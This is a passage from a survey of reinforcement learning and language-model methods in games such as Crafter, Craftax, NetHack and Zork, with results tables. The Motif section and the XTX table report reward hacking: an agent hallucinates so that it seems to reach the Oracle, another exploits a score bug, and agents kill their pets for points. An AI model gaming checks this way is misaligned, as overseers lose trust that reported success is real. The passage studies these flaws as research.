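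At every step the model answered nine fixed questions, including which objects were nearby, what the most urgent subtasks were and whether it met the requirements for each possible action. Each question came with only the earlier answers it depended on, and the answer to the last question was the action.

The model averaged a reward of 12.3 over five games. DreamerV3, the best RL agent with a million steps of training, averaged 11.7, and human experts averaged 14.3. The model's lead over DreamerV3 is much larger on Hafner's score, 27.3% to 14.5%, but that score includes the RL agents' early training episodes. The reward excludes them, so it is the fairer comparison, and by that measure the two are nearly equal.

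Wu and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what mattered.

| What the model had | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Notes on the whole paper | 12.3 |
| Notes without the rule that a wooden pickaxe requires a table | 9.4 |
| Only the list of actions and their requirements | 8.2 |
| No notes | 0.5 |
| Notes, but only the final question | 2.4 |
| Notes, with the older model GPT-3.5 | 3.3 |
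| Random actions | 2.1 |

Without the notes, GPT-4 did worse than random play, so general knowledge of survival games was not enough. With only the list of requirements, it earned two thirds of the full reward. But the notes were useless to a model that could not reason with them at every step. When the notes left out the rule about the table, the model worked it out by trial, though this took some time.

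The model also missed what the paper left out. It never placed a stone, because the paper does not mention any benefit in doing so, while DreamerV2 placed one in 29% of its training episodes. Its knowledge replaced a million steps of exploration in this game, but the model did not improve with practice, and each game cost up to $270 in 2023.

### What a billion steps can do

Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote Crafter in *Craftax* so that both the game and the learning algorithm run on a graphics processor, which made it about 250 times faster. A billion steps, equal to more than six years of non-stop play at human speed, took under an hour.

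With that many steps, PPO reached about 90% of the maximum reward in the rewritten game, Craftax-Classic. The human experts' 14.3 points in the original game are about 65% of its maximum. The agent mastered every achievement except collecting diamonds, which it did fairly reliably, and eating a plant, which it almost never did. Most of the difficulty in Hafner's experiments therefore came from too few attempts, but more attempts hardly helped the agent eat a plant, which involves a long delay.

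*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) reports a PPO run of 100 billion steps on Craftax-Classic. Improvement slowed after 10 billion steps, so the researchers mainly studied the agent at that point. That version collected a diamond in 35% of 10,000 test episodes, nearly three times the human experts' rate in Crafter, but it still had trouble with diamonds and plants.

World models can reduce the amount of play an agent needs to do well. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (2025) describes the first agent to exceed the human experts' reward on Craftax-Classic after only a million steps. The agent trains its policy on real play at first, and later on the world model's predictions as well. By August 2025, the trained expert policy in *CrafterDojo* (2025) beat the human expert on each of Crafter's 22 achievements.

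### Craftax: nine floors

The full version, Craftax, adds much of what makes NetHack hard. It has nine floors, 65 achievements, 19 kinds of creature and potions whose effects change from game to game. One of its designers, who knew the rules thoroughly and had unlimited time to think, needed about five hours to complete every achievement in one run.

Matthews and colleagues first gave one point for every achievement, as in Crafter. Agents that entered the dungeon soon died, so they learned to stay out, just as NetHack agents learn to stay near the entrance. The designers therefore made harder achievements worth 3, 5 or 8 points, for a maximum total of 226.

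After a billion steps, agents had learned the basic achievements and some intermediate ones, but almost none of the rest. PPO with memory, a network that carries information from step to step, entered the first dungeon floor much more often than PPO without it. Three exploration bonuses, including RND, did not raise the reward, and one called E3B lowered it considerably. Matthews and colleagues suspect that the achievements already provide enough reward to learn from and that the bonus distracts the agent. E3B did widen what agents tried, since they ate more plants. Training PPO with memory for 10 billion steps barely helped.

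| Agent | Experience in the game | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer world model, 2025 | 1 million steps | 5.4% |
| Improved world model, 2026 | 1 million steps | 7.1% |
| PPO with transformer memory, 2026 | 2 billion steps | 18.5% |
| The same with a rule-based curriculum, 2026 | 2 billion steps | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a guided harness, 2026 | none | 15.8% (five games) |
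| GPT-6 Astra with a guided harness, 2026 | none | 51.4% (one game) |
| A designer of Craftax | about 5 hours | 100% (best run) |

Among agents trained on little experience, those with world models score highest. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) reports the 7.1% result. But the world model explains only a small part of the progress. In the 2025 experiments, with the same number of steps, an agent without a world model reached 4.6%, compared with 5.4% for an agent with one.

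Among agents trained for billions of steps, memory and the choice of what to practise improved results. *Multi-Agent Craftax* reported in November 2025 that the best agent had reached 18% of the maximum. In *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) raised a similar agent to 20.7% with hand-written rules that choose which achievement it should practise next. The rules also let it start some episodes in a newly generated world with the equipment and progress it had reached earlier. Like Go-Explore, this method returns the agent to earlier progress before it explores further, but it does not require the same map.

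That part of the method may not be essential. When Zhu and colleagues removed either the inherited progress or the adjustment of difficulty, the average reward stayed about the same. Removing both left the average at 20.0%, still above plain PPO, but results varied more between runs. An earlier method, in which a large language model writes the practice levels, reached 21.5%.

Total reward can also hide large differences in skill. Zhu and colleagues compared two training schemes that ended with almost identical rewards, 44.5 and 44.6 points. Agents trained under the first scheme killed a gnome warrior on the second dungeon floor in 17% of games, while those trained under the second did so in 2%. The second scheme let agents practise a skill only after they had mastered all its prerequisites. In the first round of experiments, agents entered the Gnomish Mines in at most 20% of games, below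 the required 30%, so they never directly practised 27 later achievements.

The deepest floors remain out of reach for trained agents. *CODE-SHARP* (February 2026) reported that agents were limited to the first four levels, and Zhu and colleagues' agents did not solve the achievements on the deepest floors either.

Language models have begun to do better, but their scores depend heavily on how the game is shown to them. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Craftax with three kinds of input. The model averaged 0.3% of the maximum reward with Craftax's own text descriptions, 3.7% with screen images and 11.4% with a grid of text symbols that keeps the map's layout. With the grid, a harness that kept notes and gave advice for each floor raised the average to 15.8% at the highest reasoning setting, compared with about 11% for a harness that kept only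 the conversation.

GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4% with the same harness, more than twice the average of the best trained agents, but it played only one game. Some of its knowledge of Craftax also came from the researchers' floor-by-floor advice, as some of SPRING's came from Hafner.

### How far the results carry over

Results on the two versions of Craftax suggest that success on a small game may not carry over to a larger one. The first floor of the full game is essentially Craftax-Classic, in which PPO earns about 90% of the maximum reward. The full game adds eight more floors, and similar agents earn less than a fifth of its maximum reward. With a million steps, world models beat human experts on Craftax-Classic but reached about 5% of the maximum reward on the full game.

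The best network size can depend on the task. Samvelyan and colleagues compared three sizes on five MiniHack tasks. The two larger networks performed alike. The smallest did better than both on the three-room Corridor, but did poorly in a dark room with monsters and traps and in a task about luring rats into a passage to fight them one by one.

Small games may also give agents help that a full game lacks. Craftax gives points for dozens of intermediate steps, and its designers adjusted those points until agents went downstairs. An agent that makes progress in Craftax has not necessarily learned to explore when rewards are rare.

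Samvelyan and colleagues propose teaching agents skills in MiniHack and transferring them to NetHack, but they tested transfer only between small levels. Hand-written routines carry over directly because both games run on the same engine. With such routines, GPT-5 was nearly perfect at Corridor but remained far from winning NetHack.

Much of this gap follows from the same arithmetic as the combination lock. An agent that succeeds at each of ten separate tasks 90% of the time completes all ten in a row only 35% of the time, and a full game also requires it to work out which task comes next. Failure in a small game is somewhat more informative than success, since an agent that cannot find a key in one large room is unlikely to find one in a dungeon. It is still not conclusive, because direct training failed on the two-room level with every obstacle, while the agent that PAIRED had trained on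 easier rooms improved at it.

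## Motif: a language model's preferences as the reward in NetHack

Exploration bonuses did little for agents in NetHack and Craftax, where nearly every state is new and most new states do not matter. A person exploring a dungeon heads for doors and staircases because they know what these are for. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) gave RL agents some of this knowledge by turning a language model's judgements about game events into a reward. The language model only has to judge whether an event is good, which is often easier than making the event happen. It never plays, so it does not need to read the map or know which key does what.

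### From messages to a reward

NetHack describes events in short messages, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!", which appear on 10 to 20% of screens. To collect a varied set of messages, Klissarov and colleagues trained ten PPO agents on the game's score for a billion steps each, saving 100 games from each agent after every 100 million steps. They then drew 500,000 random pairs of messages from these games. Because only the messages mattered, the recordings did not need to include key presses or rewards, and the agents did not have to play well.

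They then gave each pair to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. They prompted the model to summarize its knowledge of NetHack, analyse the two messages and choose the better one or neither. The prompt also included a one-sentence hint that good players raise their score by killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs. The model gave a usable answer for about 90% of the pairs.

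The next step fits a reward model to these choices. This is a small network with adjustable weights φ that reads a message *o* and outputs a number *r*_φ(*o*). The difference between the numbers for two messages determines *p*, the network's estimate of the probability that the language model prefers the first:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_\phi(o_1) - r_\phi(o_2))}}$$

Training minimizes the average loss over all pairs. The loss for one pair depends on the language model's choice:

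$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if it chose the first message} \\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if it chose the second message} \\ -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\bigl(p\,(1-p)\bigr) & \text{if it chose neither} \end{cases}$$

In one pair, the first message was "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." The second was "It's solid stone," which appears when the hero bumps into a wall. Llama 2 chose the first. Its explanation was that the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon and that the helm would help in fights. The first reason is wrong, since a staircase up leads back towards the entrance, but the choice is still sensible.

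Suppose the reward model initially gives both messages a reward of 0. Each choice then has a predicted probability of 0.5, and the loss for this pair is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If training raises the first message's reward to 1 and lowers the second's to −1, the probability of the language model's choice rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If the rewards were reversed, the loss would be 2.13. For another pair, an empty message and "It's solid stone.", Llama 2 chose neither. The loss for a tie is smallest when both messages get the same reward, so training on this pair moves their rewards closer together.

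After the language model had compared many pairs of messages, the highest rewards went to messages about opening doors, finding hidden passages, moving boulders, going downstairs and killing monsters. Messages about kicking a kitten or collapsing under a heavy load ranked near the bottom. The language model also tended to prefer longer messages, which adds some error to the reward.

Finally, an ordinary PPO agent trains on this reward, either alone or added to a reward from the game. Two adjustments make the reward easier to learn from. Messages that score below the median give no reward, which removes some of the noise. The reward for any other message is its score divided by the cube of the number of times it has appeared in the current game, so the second appearance gives an eighth of the first reward and the third gives a 27th. The total reward from repeating one message is therefore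 at most about 1.2 times the first reward. Without this division, agents got stuck trying to use weapons and armour that their limited set of actions did not let them use.

The language model runs only before the agent's training begins, so it does not slow that training down. PPO ran at about 20,000 steps per second on one graphics processor, or a billion steps in about 14 hours.

### Results against the score and exploration bonuses

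On the score task, agents trained only on Motif's reward scored higher than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did best. RND and two newer exploration bonuses did not significantly improve on training with the score alone. A version that rewarded every message equally, without the language model's preferences, also did clearly worse than Motif, so the gain came from the preferences and not just from rewarding messages.

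An agent can outscore the one trained on score because they play differently. The agent trained on score hurried downstairs for the points that each new dungeon level brings, and met strong monsters before it was ready for them. The agent trained on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and lived longer. The agent trained on both rewards used these fighting skills to go deeper, but died somewhat sooner.

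Klissarov and colleagues also tested four tasks, each with a single rare reward of 50 points. In three of them the hero gets it by reaching dungeon level 2, 3 or 4, and in the fourth by finding the Oracle.

| Task | Task reward only | Task reward with RND | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach level 2 | learned | best final result | learned fastest |
| Reach level 3 | 0% | 0% | clear progress, even without the task reward |
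| Reach level 4 | 0% | 0% | clear progress, even without the task reward |
| Find the Oracle | no progress | no progress | about 30%, with the task reward |

Some of the other baselines also made gains on level 4 when they received the task reward. No baseline made meaningful progress on the Oracle task, and no earlier method had done so without human demonstrations.

Motif also makes credit assignment easier. An exploration bonus rewards the agent for arriving somewhere new, and the agent has to learn that opening a door made this possible. Motif rewards opening the door itself, because the language model's preferences reflect an expectation that doors lead somewhere. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of RL methods that build long behaviours out of shorter ones, classes such rewards as process-based, meaning that they are given for steps along the way instead of only for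 the outcome.

The quality of the reward depends on the language model. On the task of reaching level 3, success rose as the size of the Llama 2 model increased from 7 billion to 13 billion to 70 billion parameters. The agent trained with the largest model also found the Oracle much more consistently than those trained with the other two. When Klissarov and colleagues removed a one-sentence hint about good play from the prompt, the agent still scored well, so the model could identify what matters in NetHack without the hint. Including it improved the score considerably.

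Changing that sentence changed how the agent played. When the request was for agents that collect gold, the agent collected more than twice as much gold as it did under the prompt without a hint. A request for agents that fight raised kills by 150%, but a request for agents that go downstairs raised descents by only 17%. To keep descending, an agent must survive on the deeper levels, and a preference for stairs does not teach it to survive.

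### Hallucinating the Oracle

The Oracle lives several levels down, but Motif's successful agent almost never left level 1. It waited there, often for thousands of steps, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations, then killed it and ate the corpse. A hallucinating hero sees monsters as randomly chosen creatures. The agent then found a monster and stayed beside it without attacking, even if the monster attacked first, until the monster looked like the Oracle. The learning environment checks only whether an Oracle appears to be next to the hero, so it recorded a success.

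*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) includes this episode among 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the researchers working with them. It gives the agent's success rate as 40%, while the original paper reports roughly 30%.

An agent trained only on the task reward never found this trick, and one trained only on Motif's reward played sensibly. Klissarov and colleagues call the effect "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour can lead to cheating when an agent pursues their sum.

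The agent cheated on the sparse reward that was supposed to define success, not on the dense reward that Motif added. Küttler and colleagues had offered 1,000 points for reaching the Oracle in their 2020 version of the task, and earlier agents had never exposed the flaw in the check. Such flaws can go unnoticed when no agent earns the reward. Motif's reward taught the agent to survive long enough, and to interact with enough different things in the game, to find this one. Dharna and colleagues conclude that researchers should never assume an environment is free of such loopholes, since a more capable search may find one that earlier methods missed.

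Dense substitutes for a sparse reward have their own problems, as when agents stayed on NetHack's first levels to collect points. The score also encourages agents to kill their own pets, because the kill earns points and a living pet takes kills from the hero. Agents trained on the score killed their pets in 99.4% of games, while agents trained on Motif's reward alone did so in about 33%, with large differences between runs. The language model's preferences were closer to what human players want, though not reliably. Motif's reward also lacks the mathematical form that would guarantee that adding it leaves the best policy unchanged.

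Klissarov and colleagues then changed the check so that a hallucinating hero could not pass it. An agent with both rewards still found the real Oracle in some games, though less often than it had passed the original check by hallucinating. This supports the claim that Motif helps with rare rewards, but the 30% figure overstates how much it helps.

The agent's behavior also depended on the wording of the prompt. A second prompt asked the language model for nearly the same thing, but told it to comment on its uncertainty and to pick the message more likely to show improvement. On the score task, the two prompts gave similar results. On the Oracle task, the agent trained with the second prompt went down the dungeon and looked for the Oracle as intended. D'Oro, in *wireheading and misalignment by composition on nethack*, also stresses that the cheating appears only with some wordings. The researchers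 could not have told from the two prompts which agent would cheat, and found out only by watching the agents play.

### ELLM: a language model that proposes goals

A few months before Motif, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) used a language model's knowledge differently in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*. Their method, ELLM, prompts the model to suggest what the agent should do next and rewards the agent for doing it. They tested it in Crafter without the game's own rewards.

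At each step, a program describes in words what the agent can see, and the language model Codex suggests goals such as chopping down a tree. Another program describes what the agent has just done. A smaller language model, *E*, converts the description *c* and each suggested goal *g*_i into lists of numbers, and the method compares them by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two texts mean nearly the same thing. The reward is

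$$r = \max_i \cos\bigl(E(c),\,E(g_i)\bigr)$$

if this exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. Each goal pays only once per episode.

Du and colleagues made the search harder by replacing Crafter's general-purpose "do" button with specific pairs of verbs and objects, many of them useless, such as drinking a tree. They also made parts of the game easier, for instance by halving the wood needed for a table. ELLM's agents unlocked about six achievements per episode. Agents trained with RND and two other methods that reward novelty unlocked fewer than three, and an agent rewarded for exactly the right goals unlocked nine.

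About 65% of Codex's suggestions were sensible and possible at that moment. Wrong suggestions did less harm than missing ones, because an agent gets no reward for a goal it cannot achieve. But Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which a person who knows Minecraft would make early on and which most of Crafter's later achievements require. This omission kept the agent from most of the game, much as a single weak step usually keeps a pretrained policy from opening the combination lock.

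Du and colleagues found the same dependence on the model's accuracy in a simulated household, where an agent had to put misplaced objects away. Agents learned much more in the two test scenes where the language model recognized about 86 to 88% of the correct places than in the two where it recognized 50% and 67%.

Training without the game's rewards is useful only if it helps with later tasks. When Du and colleagues continued training the Crafter agents directly on a new task, the agents did badly. Training a new agent and letting the old one choose half of its exploratory moves worked better. Of the methods they compared this way, only ELLM had some success on all seven test tasks.

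### MaestroMotif: separate rewards for separate skills

Motif gives an agent a single reward, which works less well when a task has several stages, because going down in NetHack can be right at one stage and wrong at another. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) divides the game into five skills, each with its own reward. The Discoverer explores a level and fights, the Descender and the Ascender look for stairs down and up, the Merchant trades with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to check whether items are cursed.

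For each skill, the researchers wrote a sentence or two describing the behaviour they wanted. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters then compared pairs of game events against that description, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices, as in Motif. Messages alone did not distinguish the skills, so they also gave the language model the hero's dungeon and experience levels and how these had changed over the last 100 steps. Without these numbers, performance fell to almost 30% of what it was with them.

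The pairs came from games that a Motif agent played and from human games on the public NetHack server. The human recordings lack key presses, which had made them almost useless for imitation learning. Judging events does not require key presses, and adding the recordings improved the results.

A larger version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, wrote Python code that decides when each skill may start and stop and which skill comes next. During training, this code alternated between sending the hero down and up, and called the Merchant or the Worshipper when the hero met a shopkeeper or an altar. PPO trained one network for all five skills, with an input that indicates which skill is active.

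The skills had to be trained together in the same game. When each had its own episodes, most skills never learned their task, because a Merchant that cannot explore or fight, for example, rarely reaches a shop. In shared games, the Discoverer and the stair-finding skills improved first and then brought the hero to places where the other skills could be trained.

For a new task, the language model writes a program that calls the existing skills, and the agent needs no further training. The comparison methods in the table needed several days of GPU time to train on each task, except the language model that chose the moves itself.

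| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif, trained for the task | RL on task reward and score | Language model choosing the moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Reach the Oracle's level | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Reach the town in the Mines | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Collect gold and kill 25 monsters on levels 1 to 3, then quit | 24.8% | 0% | not tested | 0% |
| Reach experience level 4, then sell an item and survive | 7.1% | 0% | not tested | 0% |
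| Eat in the Mines when hungry, then reach the Oracle's level | 7.9% | 0% | not tested | 0% |

Testing whether the hero has reached the Oracle's level, instead of whether an Oracle seems to be nearby, also removes the reason to hallucinate.

The last three tasks show how the method deals with long horizons. A program stores the order of the stages using a few variables, such as whether the hero has already eaten, so no network has to learn the link between a meal in the Mines and a reward many hundreds of turns later. Each skill requires learning only a much shorter part of the task.

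The researchers supplied a good deal of knowledge. They chose the five skills, and for the task of eating in the Mines their prompt explained how the dungeon's branches connect and which skill finds food. To check whether this information explained the results, they also gave it to Motif and to the language model that chose its own moves. Motif still reached the Mines in 9% of games and the language model in 0.3%, so dividing the game into skills mattered more than the extra information.

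### Later methods, and what they leave to reinforcement learning

Motif needs a game that describes events in text, and it fixes the reward before the agent starts to play. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) instead learns the reward while the agent trains in NetHack. It has the language model label single messages as helpful or unhelpful, rather than compare two.

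*SENSEI* (2025) uses images instead of text. A model that understands images and language picks the more interesting of two pictures from a game or simulation, and a reward model learns from these choices. The agent also learns a world model, so it can estimate how interesting a situation would be before reaching it. It receives a second reward for trying things whose outcome the world model cannot yet predict well. In both test environments, the agent collected more reward than Plan2Explore, an exploration method that doesn't use a language model.

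Du and colleagues proposed adding a novelty reward as one remedy for blind spots like the missing pickaxe, since novelty can lead an agent to things missing from the language model's suggestions. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also combines a reward for unfamiliar states with one for states that a language model rates as important to the task.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), the language model writes the reward as a Python function from a description of the game. PPO briefly trains an agent on this reward, a program checks the results for known kinds of failure, and the language model revises the function, up to three times. A check like this could catch a reward that teaches nothing, but it would probably have missed the hallucination trick, which appeared only after an agent had learned to survive for thousands of steps.

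All these methods make rewards more frequent and add some common sense about what is worth doing, but they do not teach the agent how to do it. Rewards based on Llama 2's preferences were enough to train a good agent, but Llama 2 made no progress when Klissarov and colleagues let it choose the moves in their 2023 tests. The agent trained with PPO still had to learn to walk, fight and find stairs from an enormous amount of play. Collecting Motif's messages alone took agents that had played 10 billion steps in total, although any sufficiently varied set of recordings would work.

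People can also design frequent rewards themselves. The two-level agent of Matthews and colleagues regularly reached the Mines and the Oracle with five hand-chosen rewards. Researchers already know that armour, food and stairs matter in NetHack, so the language model mostly saves them the work of writing a reward for each behaviour they want.

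## Text adventures: Zork, Jericho and TextWorld

In a text adventure, the program describes a place in a few sentences, the player types a command, and the program describes the result. The genre became popular in the early 1980s through Zork, whose creators released the first version for a mainframe computer in 1977 and later founded Infocom to sell it. Motif used a language model to judge NetHack's short messages, but in a text adventure the whole game is text. Text adventures are also harder than Atari games and NetHack in one way, because the player has to put each command into words instead of pressing one of a fixed set of keys.

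### From the mailbox to the troll

Zork I starts in an open field west of a white house, next to a small mailbox. The command "open mailbox" reveals a leaflet, and "take leaflet" gets the reply "Taken", but neither earns any points. The player earns the first 10 points by typing "south" and "east" to walk around the house, then "open window", then "west" to climb in.

The living room contains a trophy case, a sword, a brass lantern and a large rug. Moving the rug uncovers a trap door to an underground world. The player aims to collect 20 treasures, and earns points for first picking up each one and again for putting it in the trophy case, up to a maximum of 350.

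Zork players need to know already that a lantern lights dark places and that a sword works better on a troll than bare hands. The trap door to the cellar locks behind the player. The cellar is dark, and a monster called a grue eats people who wander around without a light. A troll soon blocks the way. The player can't carry everything and has to choose what to take before knowing what the cellar holds, so the effects of a bad choice appear several moves later.

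Common sense alone does not get people far either. *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, 2020) reports how ten people who knew text adventures but had never played Zork I did without a walkthrough. Five scored about 40 points and died fighting the troll, mostly because they had not brought a weapon. Three died in hidden traps with 5 to 15 points. The other two got past the troll and scored about 70.

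### Counting the commands

Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Fiction Games*, introduced Jericho, software that lets agents play text adventures written for people and uses the games' scores as rewards. It also extracts the vocabulary that each game understands. Zork I recognizes 697 words, so the number of possible four-word commands is

$$697^4 \approx 236 \text{ billion}.$$

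Finishing the game requires some five-word commands, which raises the number of possible commands to about 164 trillion. The game rejects most of them, such as "north a".

Jericho narrows the choice with templates, the sentence patterns that the game itself uses to interpret commands, such as "put … in …". Zork I has 237 templates with at most two blanks each, and any of the 697 words can go in a blank. This gives at most

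$$237 \times 697^2 \approx 115 \text{ million}$$

commands, about 2,000 times fewer than with free four-word commands. The true number is somewhat lower because some templates have one blank or none.

Only a tiny share of these commands does anything at a given moment. Hausknecht and colleagues estimate that a typical game has perhaps a hundred such "valid" commands at a time. Jericho can list them by saving the game, trying each template with the objects at hand, checking whether the game's internal state has changed, and reloading. Researchers call this list a "handicap", meaning an aid to the agent, because human players don't get one.

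Jericho's list of valid actions makes random exploration far more likely to succeed. At the start of Zork I, the list contains four commands. An agent that picks from it at random and ignores the leaflet enters the house in four commands about once in 4 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 240 tries. Without the list, an agent that fills templates with random words produces "open window" about once in 165,000 attempts, and a specific command with two blanks about once in 115 million.

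### TextWorld: games of a chosen length

Researchers cannot change Zork's length or puzzles to find out what stops an agent. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár et al., 2018) therefore introduced a program that generates new text adventures. Researchers set the number of rooms and objects, the length of the quest and the variety of the wording.

To guarantee that a game has a solution, the generator can work backwards from the goal. If the player has to eat an apple, it first puts the apple in the player's hands, then creates a fridge, puts the apple inside and closes the door. The game starts from that state, and the player can win with three commands: open the fridge, take the apple, eat it.

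The program has a winning list of commands from every position, so it can also give frequent rewards. A command that shortens the list earns a positive reward, and one that lengthens it earns a negative one. This is reward shaping in which the generator measures progress.

Côté and colleagues used TextWorld to create Treasure Hunter, a set of games with 30 levels of difficulty. The agent has to find whichever of two objects the opening message names. It scores 1 for the right object, −1 for the wrong one and 0 if it finds neither in 1,000 steps. The researchers tested two agents from earlier research, BYU and Golovin, which write their own commands, and a third that picks at random from the list of valid commands. Each agent played 100 games per level, each only once.

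| Level | Rooms | Commands in the quest | Random choice from the valid list | BYU | Golovin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

From level 11 on, BYU and Golovin used more than 800 of their 1,000 steps on average, mostly without finding either object. The random agent usually finished in about 110 steps or fewer, so knowing which commands work helped more in these games than any skill the other two had. The generated games are simpler than Zork. Each step of a quest depends only on the step before it, and the 2018 version had no other characters and no events that happen on their own. *BALROG* (2024), a collection of games for testing language models, includes Treasure Hunter and two other TextWorld games.

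In *Text-based RL Agents with Commonsense Knowledge*, Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues (2020) used the TextWorld engine to isolate the effect of missing prior knowledge. In their version, TextWorld Commonsense, the agent tidies a house by putting each object where people would expect it. In one easy game, the agent has to put dirty underpants in the washing machine rather than the clothes drier, which takes two commands. Human players came close to the minimum number of moves at every level of difficulty.

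Some agents could look up facts in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, such as that apples belong in a refrigerator. On easy games this raised the average score from 0.86 to 0.89 out of 1 and cut the number of steps from about 18 to 14. On medium games the score rose from 0.74 to 0.78. These gains are no larger than the variation between runs. Agents whose word representations came partly from ConceptNet did better, scoring 0.96 on easy games and 0.85 on medium ones.

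On hard games, which have six or seven objects and up to two rooms, the extra facts made no clear difference, and nearly every agent reached the 50-step limit. Finding the relevant fact is also hard, since only 12% of the correct object-place pairs appear in ConceptNet as a single entry. To learn that a cap goes on a hat rack, an agent has to connect the cap to a head, the head to a hat and the hat to the rack.

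### What reinforcement learning achieved in Zork I

The standard RL agent for these games is the Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN), a relative of DQN. It takes the game's text and each valid command as input, estimates each command's return, and tends to pick those with high estimates. Hausknecht and colleagues trained it for 1.6 million steps per game, and its results varied widely across Jericho's games.

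| Game | Possible commands with templates | Commands in a full solution | Average steps per reward | DRRN's share of the maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 23 million | 51 | 2 | 55% |
| Zork I | 115 million | 400 | 9 | 9% |
| Anchorhead | 1.3 billion | 531 | 15 | 0% |
| 9:05 | 7 million | 22 | 22 | 0% |

The game 9:05 resembles the combination lock. It has the smallest set of commands in the table and a short solution, but it gives its only reward at the end, and DRRN never earned it. Anchorhead gives rewards more often, but its puzzles are hard even for skilled players. In one, the player has to arrange trash cans in an alley to climb through a second-floor window. Rare rewards explain DRRN's failure in 9:05 well, but in Anchorhead missing knowledge probably mattered at least as much.

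In Zork I, the agents earned points fairly regularly and then stopped improving at around 35. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht explain that an agent can collect most of these points without fighting the troll. The test rules also limited the scores, since each game ended after 100 valid commands and a full solution takes about 400.

Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht's agent, KG-A2C, builds a knowledge graph while it plays. The graph stores facts, for example that the cellar lies below the kitchen or that the player holds a lantern. The agent chooses a command template and fills the blanks mostly with objects from the graph, so it rarely tries to use something it hasn't seen. It scored 34 points using templates instead of a ready-made list of commands.

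But in Zork I, versions without the graph also scored about 34, though they learned slightly more slowly. During training, the list of valid commands still guided the choice of templates and words, and without this guidance the agent scored nothing. A version that wrote commands word by word scored about 8, even with additional help.

In *Keep CALM and Explore* (2020), Yao, Rao and colleagues replaced the list of valid commands with a language model. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 426 transcripts of people playing text adventures, excluding all the games they would test on. Their system, CALM, proposes 30 commands at each step, and DRRN learns which to choose. In the living room of Zork I, CALM's proposals include "move rug", the command that uncovers the trap door.

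CALM scored 30.4 in Zork I, almost as much as DRRN with the valid list. Across 28 games it averaged 9.4% of the maximum score, compared with 13.0% for DRRN with the list and 5.6% for NAIL, an agent with hand-written rules and no list. Without the game transcripts, GPT-2 did not produce commands that the games could interpret. When the agent picked at random from CALM's proposals instead of learning which to choose, the average fell to 1.8%.

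*Multi-Stage Episodic Control for Strategic Exploration in Text Games* (Tuyls, Yao and colleagues, 2022) addressed the next obstacle, exploration, by dividing each playthrough into two phases. In the first, a network trained to imitate the agent's own best playthroughs returns it to the edge of what it has explored. Training favours playthroughs with high scores and, among equal scores, short ones. In the second phase, another network explores, with a bonus for commands whose effects it does not yet understand. A model predicts each command from the text before and after it, and the bonus grows with the prediction error.

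Like Go-Explore, XTX returns to the edge of what it has explored before exploring further, but it needs no saved games. In Zork I it averaged 103.4 points, more than twice as much as earlier agents, when the game's random events were the same every time, and 67.7 when they varied. It scored only 34.1 when it chose commands at random in the exploration phase, so returning to the edge was not enough in a game with so many possible commands.

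| Agent | Average score in Zork I (maximum 350) | Used the valid list |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among 11 basic commands | 0 | no |
| Template-DQN | 9.9 | in training |
| NAIL | 10.3 | no |
| CALM with DRRN | 30.4 | no |
| DRRN | 32.6 | yes |
| KG-A2C | 34 | in training |
| XTX, varying random events | 67.7 | yes |
| XTX, fixed random events | 103.4 | yes |

The comparison is rough because training time and game length differed between studies. DRRN scored about 40 when Tuyls and colleagues retrained it under their own conditions. XTX still depended on outside help. For eight of its twelve test games, though not for Zork I, the researchers added commands from walkthroughs that were missing from Jericho's list. In a game called Dragon, XTX averaged 97 points out of a possible 25 by exploiting an arithmetic bug. Its stronger search had found a flaw that weaker agents missed, as also happened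 with the hallucinated Oracle in NetHack.

### Playing without readable text

It is unclear whether these agents understood any of the English they read. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) tested this in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* by replacing each description and command with a fixed list of random numbers. The same text always produced the same numbers, but changing one word produced an unrelated list. In another version, the agent saw readable commands but only the name of its location in place of the description.

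| What DRRN received | Average score in Zork I | Average share of the maximum in 12 games |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 39.4 | 21% |
| Random numbers instead of text | 35.5 | 25% |
| Location name and readable commands | 29 | 12% |
| Full text, with extra training to guess commands from their effects | 43.1 | 23% |

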